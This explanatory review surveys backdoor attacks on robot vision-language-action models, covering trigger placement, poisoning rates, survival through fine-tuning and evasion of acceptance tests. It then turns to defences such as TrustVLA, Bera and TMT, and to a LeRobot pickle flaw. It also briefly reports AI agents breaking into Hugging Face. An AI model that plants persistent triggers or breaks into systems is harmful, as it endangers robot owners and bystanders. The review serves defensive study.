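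DropVLA comes closest to triggering a precise physical act. The simulator showed the trigger just after the arm lifted an object off the table, and the gripper opened within about 9 milliseconds on average. The training set had 432 episodes, so the lowest poisoning rate, 0.31%, means one or two poisoned episodes. But the attack depended heavily on where the trigger appeared in the image. When Xu and colleagues moved it from the corner to the centre, the success rate for the model trained on a visual trigger alone fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. This probably explains much of the drop to 20% on the real arm, where the trigger was a cube whose position in the image changed as the arm moved. An attacker might overcome this by showing the trigger in many positions during training, but Xu and colleagues did not try it.

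Researchers also disagree about whether words or objects make better triggers. Xu and colleagues found that a word alone worked every time when they poisoned 5% of episodes. At 1.25%, the average success rate was 66.67%, with a standard deviation of 57 points over three training runs, so the trigger must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of demonstrations and found that a phrase alone worked better than an object alone (66.68% against 46.21%) and better than both together. The variation Xu and colleagues saw between runs is a reason for caution about the SmolVLA result, which came from a single training run at about 1%. However, a fixed position may be easier to learn than a well-timed release.

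BackdoorVLA lets the attacker choose a whole sequence of actions, but in the experiments the arm only switched from one task to another that somebody had demonstrated. In simulation, Li and colleagues drew the hidden sequences from the same benchmark as the normal tasks. On the real arm, the planted behaviours were to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin or on a plate. A harmful sequence would need its own demonstrations, recorded on a similar arm. Success also varied with the task. On OpenVLA it was 100% in LIBERO-Object but 19.2% in LIBERO-10, whose tasks are more varied. An attempt counted as a success only if the arm carried out the chosen sequence. This measure is much stricter than BadVLA's, which counts any failure.

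State Backdoor avoids visible triggers by using the robot arm's starting pose, but the attacker needs physical access to set it. Guo and colleagues searched for a pose close enough to the usual one that a bystander wouldn't notice it, yet different enough for the model to learn. They assume the attacker is a maintenance technician who can legitimately reset the arm. They also suggest a benign use, in which a dataset's publisher plants such a pose and later uses it to check whether someone trained a model on that data.

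### The dispute over retraining

A trigger planted in a base model is useful to a saboteur only if it survives the owner's fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports that its trigger does. The paper describes planting the trigger in OpenVLA using one group of LIBERO tasks, then retraining the model on clean demonstrations from another group, for all twelve pairings. Attack success on the new tasks ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%. Success on those tasks without the trigger rose from zero to between 70% and 100%, so the retraining had changed the model.

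In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They planted backdoors in base models, fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations as an owner would, and then tested the triggers. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the attack success rate was 31.7% for BadVLA and 95.3% for their own method, INFUSE. On a real Franka arm, the rates were 36.6% and 79.8%. INFUSE also did better on SpatialVLA (91.7% against 39.4%) and on π0.5, a newer relative of π0-fast (85.9% against 45.2%).

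In INFUSE, the attacker trains the hidden behaviour only into the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least, where the owner's training is least likely to overwrite it. Zhou and colleagues compared OpenVLA's parameters before and after fine-tuning on several sets of clean demonstrations. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read joint positions. This makes sense because a new task requires new movements, while the ability to recognise a cup carries over almost unchanged.

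Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by planting the same behaviour in other parts of the model. After clean fine-tuning, attack success was 42.2% when they had trained the behaviour into the whole model and 10.8% when they had confined it to the parts that change most. This is good evidence that the behaviour's location affects whether it survives. It also shows that INFUSE depends heavily on access to the model, since someone who only uploads demonstrations cannot choose which parameters will change.

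### What the success formula measures

The *BadVLA* and INFUSE figures come from the same formula, capped at 100%:

attack success = (1 − A/B) × (C/D)

A is the sabotaged model's task success rate with the trigger present, and B is an unsabotaged model's success rate in the same scene. C and D are the two models' success rates without the trigger. The first bracket gives the share of normal performance that the trigger destroys. The second lowers the score if the sabotage makes the model perform worse without the trigger, because the owner might notice.

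For INFUSE in LIBERO-Spatial, the sabotaged model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The clean model managed 96.2% and 96.9%. So:

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 96.6%

In the same tasks, the model with BadVLA's trigger still succeeded 54.0% of the time when the trigger was present and 92.4% when it was absent:

(1 − 54.0/96.2) × (92.4/96.9) = 41.8%

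The formula measures lost task success, not injury or damage, so an arm that stops moving scores the same as one that swings at a bystander. The score is also relative to the clean model's success rate, so an attack on an unreliable robot can look stronger than it is. In one of the real tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, the clean model put an object in a box only 18% of the time. INFUSE's trigger reduced that to 2%, which the formula converts into an attack success rate of 88.9%, although failures rose only from 82% to 98% of attempts. Across the three real tasks, the clean model's success rate averaged 29.3%, so the 79.8% figure comes from an arm that already failed most of the time.

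Li and colleagues used a simpler measure for attacks meant to make a task fail. They counted every failure as a success for the attacker, which they acknowledge mixes the attack's effect with the model's own weakness. By that measure, Bühler and Schutera's clean SmolVLA would show an attack success rate of about 50% with no trigger and no attack. Ranking attack success rates from different papers therefore requires checking what each team counted.

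### Why the two teams disagree

Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the owner's fine-tuning. BadVLA's second training stage keeps the image-processing part of the model frozen. If the BadVLA team also kept that part frozen during the later retraining, the trigger was protected from changes an ordinary owner might make. Zhou and colleagues did not protect the trigger in this way.

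This explanation is incomplete, because INFUSE's measurements imply that BadVLA should have lasted fairly well. BadVLA changes the image-processing part of the model, which was among the most stable parts in those measurements. BadVLA may be weak because it never teaches a particular wrong movement. It relies on strange signals disrupting the rest of the model, and fine-tuning may make that disruption less likely. Neither team tested this.

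Both teams had an interest in their results, since BadVLA is a more important discovery if it survives retraining and INFUSE looks better if BadVLA doesn't. A third team could settle the matter by testing both attacks with the same starting weights and fine-tuning. For now, even the less favourable figure of 31.7% means retraining weakened BadVLA's trigger without reliably removing it.

Zhou and colleagues did not test SmolVLA, so the consequences for it are partly guesswork. The usual fine-tuning changes only SmolVLA's action expert, so no amount of it would overwrite a trigger in the frozen rest of the model. The trigger would still have to work through an action expert that the owner had retrained, which might weaken it.

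A trigger that arrives in a stranger's demonstrations is more fragile. If the owner trains SmolVLA in the usual way, the trigger can only end up in the action expert, which the next round of training will also change. INFUSE's figure of 10.8% for the parts that change most suggests that such a trigger could fade. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect without any separate retraining. As they trained longer on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, BackdoorVLA's success rose and then fell, probably because the clean examples came to dominate. Bühler and Schutera tested the case where the owner mixes in poisoned demonstrations and then trains no further, so no later training weakens the trigger.

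### Repeating the attacks on SmolVLA

Most of the high success rates come from the people who invented the attacks. Syeda and Elmahallawy tried four earlier attacks on SmolVLA, using two public datasets recorded on SO-100 arms. The attacks were State Backdoor, BadVLA, TabVLA (an earlier title for DropVLA) and SilentDrift, which makes the arm's movements drift gradually off course.

| Attack | Share of demonstrations poisoned | Attack success, cube sorting | Attack success, pick and place |
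|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| TabVLA (DropVLA) | 2% | 38% | 73% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy concluded that TabVLA and SilentDrift had failed to take hold at 2%, and that BadVLA had taken hold in only one of the two datasets. The SilentDrift verdict is clear. The TabVLA verdict seems inconsistent with its 73% figure, but the model also produced the attacker's action without the trigger, on 44% of normal pick-and-place images and 14% of normal cube-sorting images. The trigger therefore had some effect, but it accounts for far less than the full 73%. Some of the false matches may have occurred because opening the gripper is a normal part of picking and placing.

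The comparison shows that attacks don't transfer automatically from one model to another. Poisoning 2% of the data isn't always too little, because DropVLA worked on OpenVLA with 0.31%, and Bühler and Schutera disabled a SmolVLA arm with about 1%. The failures could come from the model, the datasets, the type of trigger or the small share of poisoned data. Syeda and Elmahallawy kept the 2% that the original papers specified but used 20% for the other two attacks, and they say they allowed for this difference when interpreting the results.

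They also developed new attacks, so they had a reason to want the earlier ones to look limited. Their attacks succeeded 43–79% of the time on the same two datasets with 20% of the demonstrations poisoned. Two of them include a second word that turns off the harmful behaviour even while the physical trigger remains. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, their success rates fell to 24–55%.

In the SmolVLA comparison, Syeda and Elmahallawy fed the model 100 recorded moments rather than running it on an arm, and counted a success when its first predicted action was close enough to the planted one. This is a reasonable test of whether the model has learned the association, but on a real arm, later actions could correct a bad first step or make it worse. They also filmed a low-cost arm abandoning a sorting task on cue, but they had scripted its movements. They left tests of a trained, poisoned model on a physical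 arm for later.

In another, more worrying retest, Li and colleagues ran BadVLA on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast in LIBERO, and the robot failed in at least 93% of attempts on every group of tasks. They did no clean retraining, so their results do little to settle the dispute with INFUSE. They also retested TabVLA and got high success rates in simulation, but six of the seven people on that team also worked on DropVLA. The two papers report the same 20% for the Franka arm, with the same model, number of trials and poisoning rate, so they probably describe the same trials and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

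### What the attacker still has to arrange

A planted trigger does nothing until somebody or something activates it. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the trigger word has to appear in the instruction, which the owner of a desktop arm normally writes. An attacker would need to get into the program that sends the instructions or choose a word the owner was likely to use. A trigger object has to be in the camera's view, and for DropVLA in roughly the right part of it. A trigger based on the arm's starting pose requires someone who can handle the arm, and that person could often do damage more directly, for example by changing its calibration. With a hidden trigger, though, the failure could happen later and look like the model's fault.

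An attacker who used a common object or word as the trigger would not need an accomplice. *BadVLA* notes that everyday items could set off a backdoor without anyone tampering with the scene. But a trigger that turns up by chance would also turn up in the owner's tests, and the owner might then reject the model. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that is rare enough to escape testing but common enough to appear eventually.

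An attacker may also struggle to poison a large enough share of the data. In a starter set of 50 episodes, 2% is one episode and 20% is ten. A stranger could slip ten recordings into such a set only if the owner added other people's recordings to it. Larger projects that pool data from many contributors, as SmolVLA's did, are more exposed.

There is therefore good evidence that a stranger who uploads data can easily plant a trigger, but not that the trigger lasts through later clean training. The best evidence for lasting triggers concerns someone who controls the base model before release. That could be the publisher, a company that trained the model for the publisher, or a person who uploads an altered copy under a familiar name. Owners can reduce the risk from strangers by training only on their own recordings, but this does not help against a base model sabotaged before they downloaded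 it.

Physical tests have given mixed results. DropVLA's success rate fell from nearly 100% in simulation to 20% on a real arm, though the real-arm test used a different model. Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA on the same model, π0-fast, in both settings, and its success rate hardly changed, at 48.23% in simulation and 50% on the Franka arm. Its trigger includes a phrase, which may have helped because camera movement doesn't affect it. Some samples were also small. In *BadVLA*'s SimplerEnv tests, every success rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests only about ten attempts per task.

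All of these experiments used real or simulated tabletop arms, and none used a robot dog or a humanoid. The arms handled objects such as cups, bottles and toy bricks, and the researchers measured whether the task was completed, but not speed, force or contact with a person. An SO-101 that lets go unexpectedly drops a toy brick, but a larger arm carrying something heavy or hot could injure someone. The likelihood of injury depends on the load, who is nearby, and whether anything other than the model limits what the arm can do.

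## Whether a buyer can find the hidden trigger

A buyer can only partly check a downloaded model for a planted trigger, although the case for open models assumes that anyone who can download a model can also inspect it. Nobody can find a trigger by reading the model's parameters, and ordinary tests will probably miss it. But a buyer who runs the model on their own computer can measure its internal signals while the robot works, and in 2026 researchers used such signals to detect several known attacks. Their detectors miss other attacks, and when triggers are rare, most alarms can be false.

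### What open weights and open data reveal

Training spreads the response to a trigger across many parameters, so no single number in the file means "mug" or "open the gripper". A buyer who has a trusted earlier version can still see which parameters have changed. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tried a repair based on this idea. They took a sabotaged OpenVLA model and reset the fifth of its parts that differed most from the clean original. In the LIBERO simulator, the BadVLA trigger still worked almost every time, and the INFUSE trigger kept about 60% of its effect. They also tried pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network. On one group of tasks, the pruned model failed all 500 attempts even when no trigger was present. Comparing parameters also requires a clean original, which a buyer doesn't have if the publisher sabotaged the base model.

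Published training data is easier to search. A short script could find the repeated image and fixed arm position in Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes. BackdoorVLA's poisoned episodes would be much harder to spot, because they show an arm competently doing a plausible task. Watching all 22,900 of SmolVLA's community episodes would take a person about 98 hours, at about 460 frames each and 30 frames a second. The reviewer would also have to know which mug or phrase was out of place.

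### Why acceptance tests miss it

An acceptance test, in which the buyer runs the model on its intended tasks and counts the successes, can miss a hidden trigger. Fu and colleagues' OpenVLA models, backdoored with BadVLA, succeeded in about 97% of 2,000 simulated runs without the trigger and in none of 2,000 runs with it. A buyer who tried only the normal runs would have accepted the models.

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one run in 1,000. The probability of meeting it at least once in n test runs is:

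1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a hidden trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each test run, a buyer who does 100 runs has a 9.5% chance of encountering it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or 25 hours of arm time at 30 seconds each, not counting the time to reset the scene. If the trigger is an object that only the attacker would bring, ordinary runs will not reveal it, however many the buyer does.

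The buyer could instead search deliberately, by adding common words to the instruction. Testing 10,000 words one at a time on the arm would take 83 hours, and testing every ordered pair of them would take 95 years. Open weights make the search much faster, because the buyer can feed the model recorded images and altered instructions without moving the arm. But harmless words also disturb these models. Bühler and Schutera's trigger word hampered even their unpoisoned SmolVLA, so the search would flag many words that aren't triggers. A trigger can also be an object or an arm pose, and the buyer has no list of those to test.

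A buyer who does encounter the trigger may not recognise it. A robot that normally succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of failing five given attempts in a row, and about a 25% chance of such a streak somewhere in 20 attempts. Five failures after a new mug appears on the table are therefore weak evidence that the mug is the trigger. Alternating runs with and without the mug is a better test. If the robot fails all ten runs with the mug and about half of those without it, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

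Sabotage can also make the model worse at its ordinary task without the buyer noticing. Fu and colleagues trained π0.5 to put toy strawberries in a bowl using a real arm. The clean version succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, and a version sabotaged with BadVLA succeeded in 17 of 30 when the trigger was absent. A buyer with only the sabotaged version couldn't make this comparison and might assume the model was just mediocre.

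### What the undetectable-backdoor theorem proves

Better tests can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the model approve any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

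Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved different results depending on how much the inspector can see.

A trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a mechanism that checks each input for a digital signature, the same kind of code that proves who sent a message. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree would be computationally infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this kind of backdoor can survive further training. But the owner of an open-weight model can also examine its architecture. TechTalks'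 *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) explained that an engineer who looked closely at the architecture could see the added signature mechanism.

The other result applies even when the inspector has everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that these backdoors are undetectable in two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs rely on assumptions similar to those used in cryptography, namely that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are too hard for any efficient program.

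This result rules out a scanner that could certify every possible model, but some backdoors in robot models may still be detectable. The proofs concern models that sort inputs into two classes and are much simpler than SmolVLA and OpenVLA, which have many layers and produce movements. BadVLA, INFUSE and DropVLA use neither of the paper's constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted by data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier work had found statistical traces of them.

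*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of that expectation for backdoors in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker runs a training procedure that learns the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately.

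But the defender must already have examples known to contain the trigger, and a buyer who has never seen the robot misbehave has none. Kaneko says such examples would normally come from deliberate attack testing or from investigating an incident. The proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a secret directly into the weights, so it is more reassuring about a stranger who uploads demonstrations than about a publisher who controls the finished model. Kaneko's experiments used language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has yet repeated them on a robot.

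### TrustVLA

TrustVLA, which Fu and colleagues published in July 2026, monitors the model while the robot works instead of searching for the trigger in advance. It is designed to remove the trigger from the camera image before the arm reacts.

The method depends on a pattern that Fu and colleagues found in models with BadVLA and INFUSE triggers. OpenVLA divides a camera image into a 16 × 16 grid and represents each square with a token. At every layer of the model, TrustVLA calculates an uncertainty value for each token:

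uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

V is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary, and E is the total strength with which the token points to any of them. In a normal scene, the uncertainty varies from one part of the image to another. A trigger makes it more uniform in the later layers. Suppose two squares of the image have E values of V and 3V, giving uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies both E values by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

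The defence has five steps:

1. The owner records a small set of runs without the trigger, and TrustVLA sets an alarm threshold slightly above most of their scores.
2. While the robot works, TrustVLA combines the flattening with two related signs into one score for each camera image. A score above the threshold makes the image suspicious.
3. TrustVLA then searches for small regions to which the model gives unusually high weight in its late layers.
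4. It temporarily masks each candidate region and recalculates the score. If the score returns to normal, the region probably contains the trigger. A region can cover at most 16 of the 256 squares.
5. It fills in the region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If masking doesn't restore a normal score, the system is meant to stop the robot.

Fu and colleagues compared this defence with simpler ones on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Attack success here means the share of its trigger-free success rate that the model loses when the trigger is present.

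| Defence on OpenVLA | Average attack success, BadVLA | Average attack success, INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing the image or adding noise | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting the fifth of the model that changed most | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 trigger-free runs for either attack. It missed 11 of the 2,000 runs with a BadVLA trigger and none of those with an INFUSE trigger.

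In the dispute over retraining, Fu and colleagues' results support the claim that INFUSE survives an owner's training. They fine-tuned the INFUSE models on clean demonstrations before testing them, and without a defence, the trigger still made every attempt fail. They did not report the same test for BadVLA, so their results don't settle whether its trigger survives retraining. INFUSE's persistence did not make it harder to catch, probably because a trigger in the most stable parts of a model still has to change the signals that lead to movement.

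Fu and colleagues got these results on the same two attacks they studied when designing the detector, so the results don't show how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack. In a small additional test, they trained two versions of a backdoor to imitate normal internal signals. TrustVLA still caught all 50 triggered runs of each, but a determined attacker might be better at evading it.

TrustVLA worked less well on a real arm. With the trigger present, the sabotaged π0.5 succeeded once in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 on the strawberry task and 24 of 30 on block stacking. Although the robot still failed half its strawberry attempts, the formula gives an attack success rate of only 11.8%, because it compares the 15 successes with the sabotaged model's usual 17.

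To use TrustVLA, the owner must run the model on a computer where software can read the model's internal signals and alter its camera images. A company that offers the model only through a remote server would have to run the defence itself. Open weights do help here, because they let the owner install a monitor without the developer's permission. The owner also needs enough normal recordings to calibrate the defence. In a test on saved samples, the false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five calibration samples and 2.5% with 40.

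TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger occupies a small, removable part of it. It does not claim to handle trigger words, arm poses used as triggers, or changes to the whole image, such as a colour filter. It also does not claim to handle triggers that are part of the task. For example, if the trigger is the cup the robot has to pick up, painting it out would remove the robot's target from the image.

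### Redrawing the image

An earlier defence called Bera, described in *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), also removes suspicious parts of the image. It uses successful runs to measure what normal image tokens look like, then flags tokens that are unusually far from the normal average and also receive unusual attention in the model's deeper layers. It masks the matching parts of the picture, and a separate network redraws them. The owner must train that network on images from the robot's own tasks but doesn't need to retrain the robot model.

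The planted movements in this experiment, which included hitting a teddy bear or the table, were more dangerous than a failed task. Across four real-robot tasks with 30 trials each, Bera reduced the share of triggered OpenVLA attempts that produced such a movement from 90–97% to 3–7%. Stopping the harmful movement did not always allow the robot to complete its original task. DexGraspVLA, another robot model in the study, did so in 74% of triggered attempts after the repair.

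The main tests used a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view. A red bottle cap, which fitted naturally into the scene, was harder to remove. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker would presumably choose an object that fitted in. Bera and TrustVLA share three researchers and both rely on attention, so their success does not independently confirm the method.

### TMT

*TMT* (October 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the detector must recognise triggers during tasks it was not trained on. The detector learns from trigger-free runs of other tasks. A robot's internal signals also change when its owner gives it a new task, so a detector trained only on the old tasks may mistake every new one for an attack.

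One part of TMT learns what the tokens normally look like when they enter the main body of the model. It uses flow matching, as SmolVLA does, but with normal tokens X in place of movements. A small network learns to predict ε − X, where ε is random noise. When the robot is working, TMT gives this network the tokens with no noise added. The random noise averages zero, so the best prediction is −X. The alarm score is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and −X, and a large score means the tokens don't resemble those from normal runs. The network also receives an average of the previous set of tokens, so it can account for what the robot was just doing.

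Another network learns how the tokens normally change from one layer of the model to the next. A trigger may produce tokens that look fairly normal on entry but then change unusually in later layers. TMT raises an alarm if either network's score passes its threshold.

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. The researchers trained TMT on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on others. They used the BadVLA and DropVLA attacks, as well as GoBA, in which a physical object makes the robot pursue a different goal. They also ran TrustVLA for comparison.

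| Attack, on new tasks | TMT: triggered runs caught | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: triggered runs caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA failed on DropVLA partly because the trigger in this test combined a word with a coloured dot, which is outside what TrustVLA is designed to detect. Its failure on GoBA is more troubling because GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which TrustVLA is supposed to handle. TrustVLA raised alarms more often on normal runs than on triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks don't fully explain this, because it detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs even after calibration on all the tasks. A team with a rival detector ran the test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

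TMT's second network, which follows changes between layers, monitors a pair of layers that TMT chooses after a first triggered run on a familiar task. The figures for new tasks therefore describe detection after that incident. Without the second network, TMT caught only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. An owner whose first triggered run came during a new task would probably get rates closer to these. *TMT* also calls its comparison post-hoc, which leaves open whether the team made some choices after seeing results.

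TMT needs trusted normal runs and access to the model's internal signals, but no description of the trigger. It isn't limited to small regions of an image, and it caught many runs of an attack that used words. The main test included neither arm-pose triggers, such as State Backdoor's, nor backdoors designed to evade TMT. Syeda and Elmahallawy found that their newer attacks evaded some detectors but not others.

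An alarm can also come too late. TMT detected BadVLA as soon as the trigger appeared, but its alarms for DropVLA came an average of 5.68 model queries later, and each query produces several movements. DropVLA can open the gripper within a fraction of a second, so the robot might drop what it is holding before the alarm.

On a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. In one recording, with an aubergine in view, the arm picked up a knife instead of the carrot it had been told to move. But TMT's result comes from only 30 attempts per task, and a much simpler detector that used the robot's state did equally well. That detector had caught 0.57% of GoBA runs in simulation, so the real-arm test may have been too easy to distinguish a good detector from a weak one.

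Nobody has published results for any of the three defences on SmolVLA, the model most relevant to a cheap arm. TrustVLA would need new settings because SmolVLA represents each image with 64 tokens instead of 256. The extra computing time may also be a problem for owners with weak hardware. Fu and colleagues measured it at an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per query on normal runs, but they used a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors for their large-scale tests.

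### What an alarm is worth

A false-alarm rate of 8.57% may sound tolerable until one considers how rarely a trigger is likely to appear. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a trigger and TMT performs as it did against GoBA. In 100,000 runs, 100 contain the trigger and TMT catches about 83 of them. It also raises false alarms on 8.57% of the other 99,900 runs, which is about 8,561. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

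83 / (83 + 8,561) = 0.96%

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. A robot that did 200 runs a day would stop about 17 times, almost always because of a false alarm, and its owner would soon be tempted to turn the detector off. Every alarm is false if the model was never sabotaged, which is presumably true of most downloads.

The BadVLA rates are much better, but even at those rates only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. DropVLA reports no false alarms, but its test seems to have had only about 250 normal runs, judging from the percentages. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, at which about one alarm in 17 would be genuine. TrustVLA's zero in 2,000 is stronger evidence, although only for the tasks and conditions on which its designers calibrated it.

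Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of a trigger than a single alarm, especially if they occur only when a particular object is present. The owner can check by removing the object and running the task again. TrustVLA makes this easier by marking the suspicious region. Even repeated alarms don't prove there is a trigger, though, because a harmless object that is new to the detector could also set it off every time.

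### Repairing the model once the trigger is known

An owner who has identified a trigger can try to train the model to ignore it. *TMT* describes a way to do this without a clean model for reference. The software makes two copies of the sabotaged model and keeps one unchanged as a teacher. It then runs two matching scenes side by side, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher receives only the trigger-free images, and its movements control the robot in both scenes. The other copy, the student, learns to produce those movements whether or not the trigger is present. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

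(student's movement without trigger − teacher's movement)² + (student's movement with trigger − teacher's movement)²

The first error preserves the model's normal skill, and the second stops the trigger from causing the planted behaviour. In preliminary simulator tests, success with the trigger present rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA, and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

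This method was far more effective than pruning or resetting weights in Fu and colleagues' tests, but it requires matching images with and without the trigger. A simulator can supply these easily. With a physical arm, the owner would have to recreate each scene closely or add the trigger to recorded images. More importantly, the owner has to know what the trigger is, so the method can't clean a newly downloaded model as a precaution. Removing a known trigger also gives no reason to expect that a second, undiscovered one is gone.

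## Attacks through the software and websites that deliver robot models

An attacker can misuse someone else's robot arm without planting a trigger in its model. Anyone who can run a program on the computer that controls the arm can send joint targets straight to the motors, no matter how carefully the owner tested the model. In 2026 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in LeRobot that allowed this. The same year, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts SmolVLA and the datasets used to train it.

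### Files that run code when opened

A program saves an object or sends it over a network as a string of bytes, and the program that reads those bytes has to rebuild the object. Some formats store only values. JSON, a common text format, holds numbers, words and lists, so a bad file will normally do no more than supply a wrong value.

Pickle, a format built into Python, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, because a Python object can be of almost any type and may need its own code to be rebuilt. An instruction can call a function with particular inputs. Python follows the instructions as it reads them, so the file's author can choose a function that runs commands on the computer that loads the file. Checking the finished object doesn't prevent this, because the commands have already run by then.

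PyTorch, the software library on which LeRobot runs its models, uses pickle to save them. The research group EleutherAI warned that a pickle file posing as a model could give an attacker full control of a user's computer without the user's knowledge. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, safetensors was created because of this danger. A safetensors file lists the names, sizes and number types of its contents, then gives the numbers, and has no way to call a function. The program that reads the file could still have had a bug, but an audit cleared the program, and Hugging Face's main model library then began installing safetensors by default.

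Safetensors protects only the weights file, not any scripts on a model's page, any dataset settings that a server interprets, or the messages a running robot may exchange with other programs. Attackers used scripts and dataset settings in 2026, and the LeRobot flaw was in the message exchange.

### The flaw in LeRobot's model server

In asynchronous mode, LeRobot used pickle for messages between the robot's computer and a separate model server. Versions up to 0.5.1 opened these messages without checking who had sent them, according to MITRE's record of the flaw, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026, CVE-2026-25874). Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore run code on it, and a malicious server could run code on the robot's computer. Storing SmolVLA in a safetensors file did not prevent this, because the unsafe format was in the messages.

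Owners may be exposed if they run the server on a shared laboratory network or on a rented machine that accepts connections from the internet, but not if they run the model on the computer that the arm is plugged into and never start the server.

MITRE's record gives the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale of severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 9.8 under an older version of the scale. The scores are high because the attack is easy, requires no password or mistake by the owner, and gives the attacker extensive control of the computer. The 9.3 doesn't reflect what the robot might do, because the record counts no effects beyond the vulnerable computer and leaves the scale's optional safety rating blank. A server that moves a desktop arm therefore scores the same as one that moves a humanoid. LeRobot supports both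 kinds of robot, and version 0.5.0 added full support for Unitree's G1 humanoid, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.5.0* (2026).

Attackers won't necessarily exploit a severe flaw. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* estimates a 0.2% chance that attackers will exploit this one within 30 days. In April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a note to MITRE's record that a demonstration of the attack was public and that attackers could automate it, but it did not classify the flaw as one that attackers were already using. The severity score assumes that the attacker has found a server to attack, and there may be few. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, but stars measure interest in the software and are a poor measure of how many people run an exposed server.

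### Whether version 0.6.0 fixed it

MITRE credits Valentin Lobstein with finding the flaw and dates its public disclosure to February 27, 2026. Ten days later, Hugging Face released version 0.5.0 with the flaw still in it. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the flaw its number, wrote in its advisory *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* that a fix was planned for version 0.6.0. That version came out on July 7, 130 days after the disclosure.

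The public records do not confirm that version 0.6.0 contains the fix. Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions "hundreds of bug fixes" but not this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 as affected and names no fixed version, even though the entry was modified nine days after the release. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists every version before 0.6.0 as affected, which implies that 0.6.0 fixes the flaw but may only reflect the plan to fix it in that version. MITRE's record lists the status of versions outside its affected range as "unknown".

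Version 0.6.0 may well be safe, but an owner should check the release notes or the server's code before relying on it. Owners who still need GR00T N1.5, an older robot model from the chip company Nvidia, also have a reason not to upgrade, because the new version dropped support for it. The announcement tells them to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1 but doesn't warn that this version is affected.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

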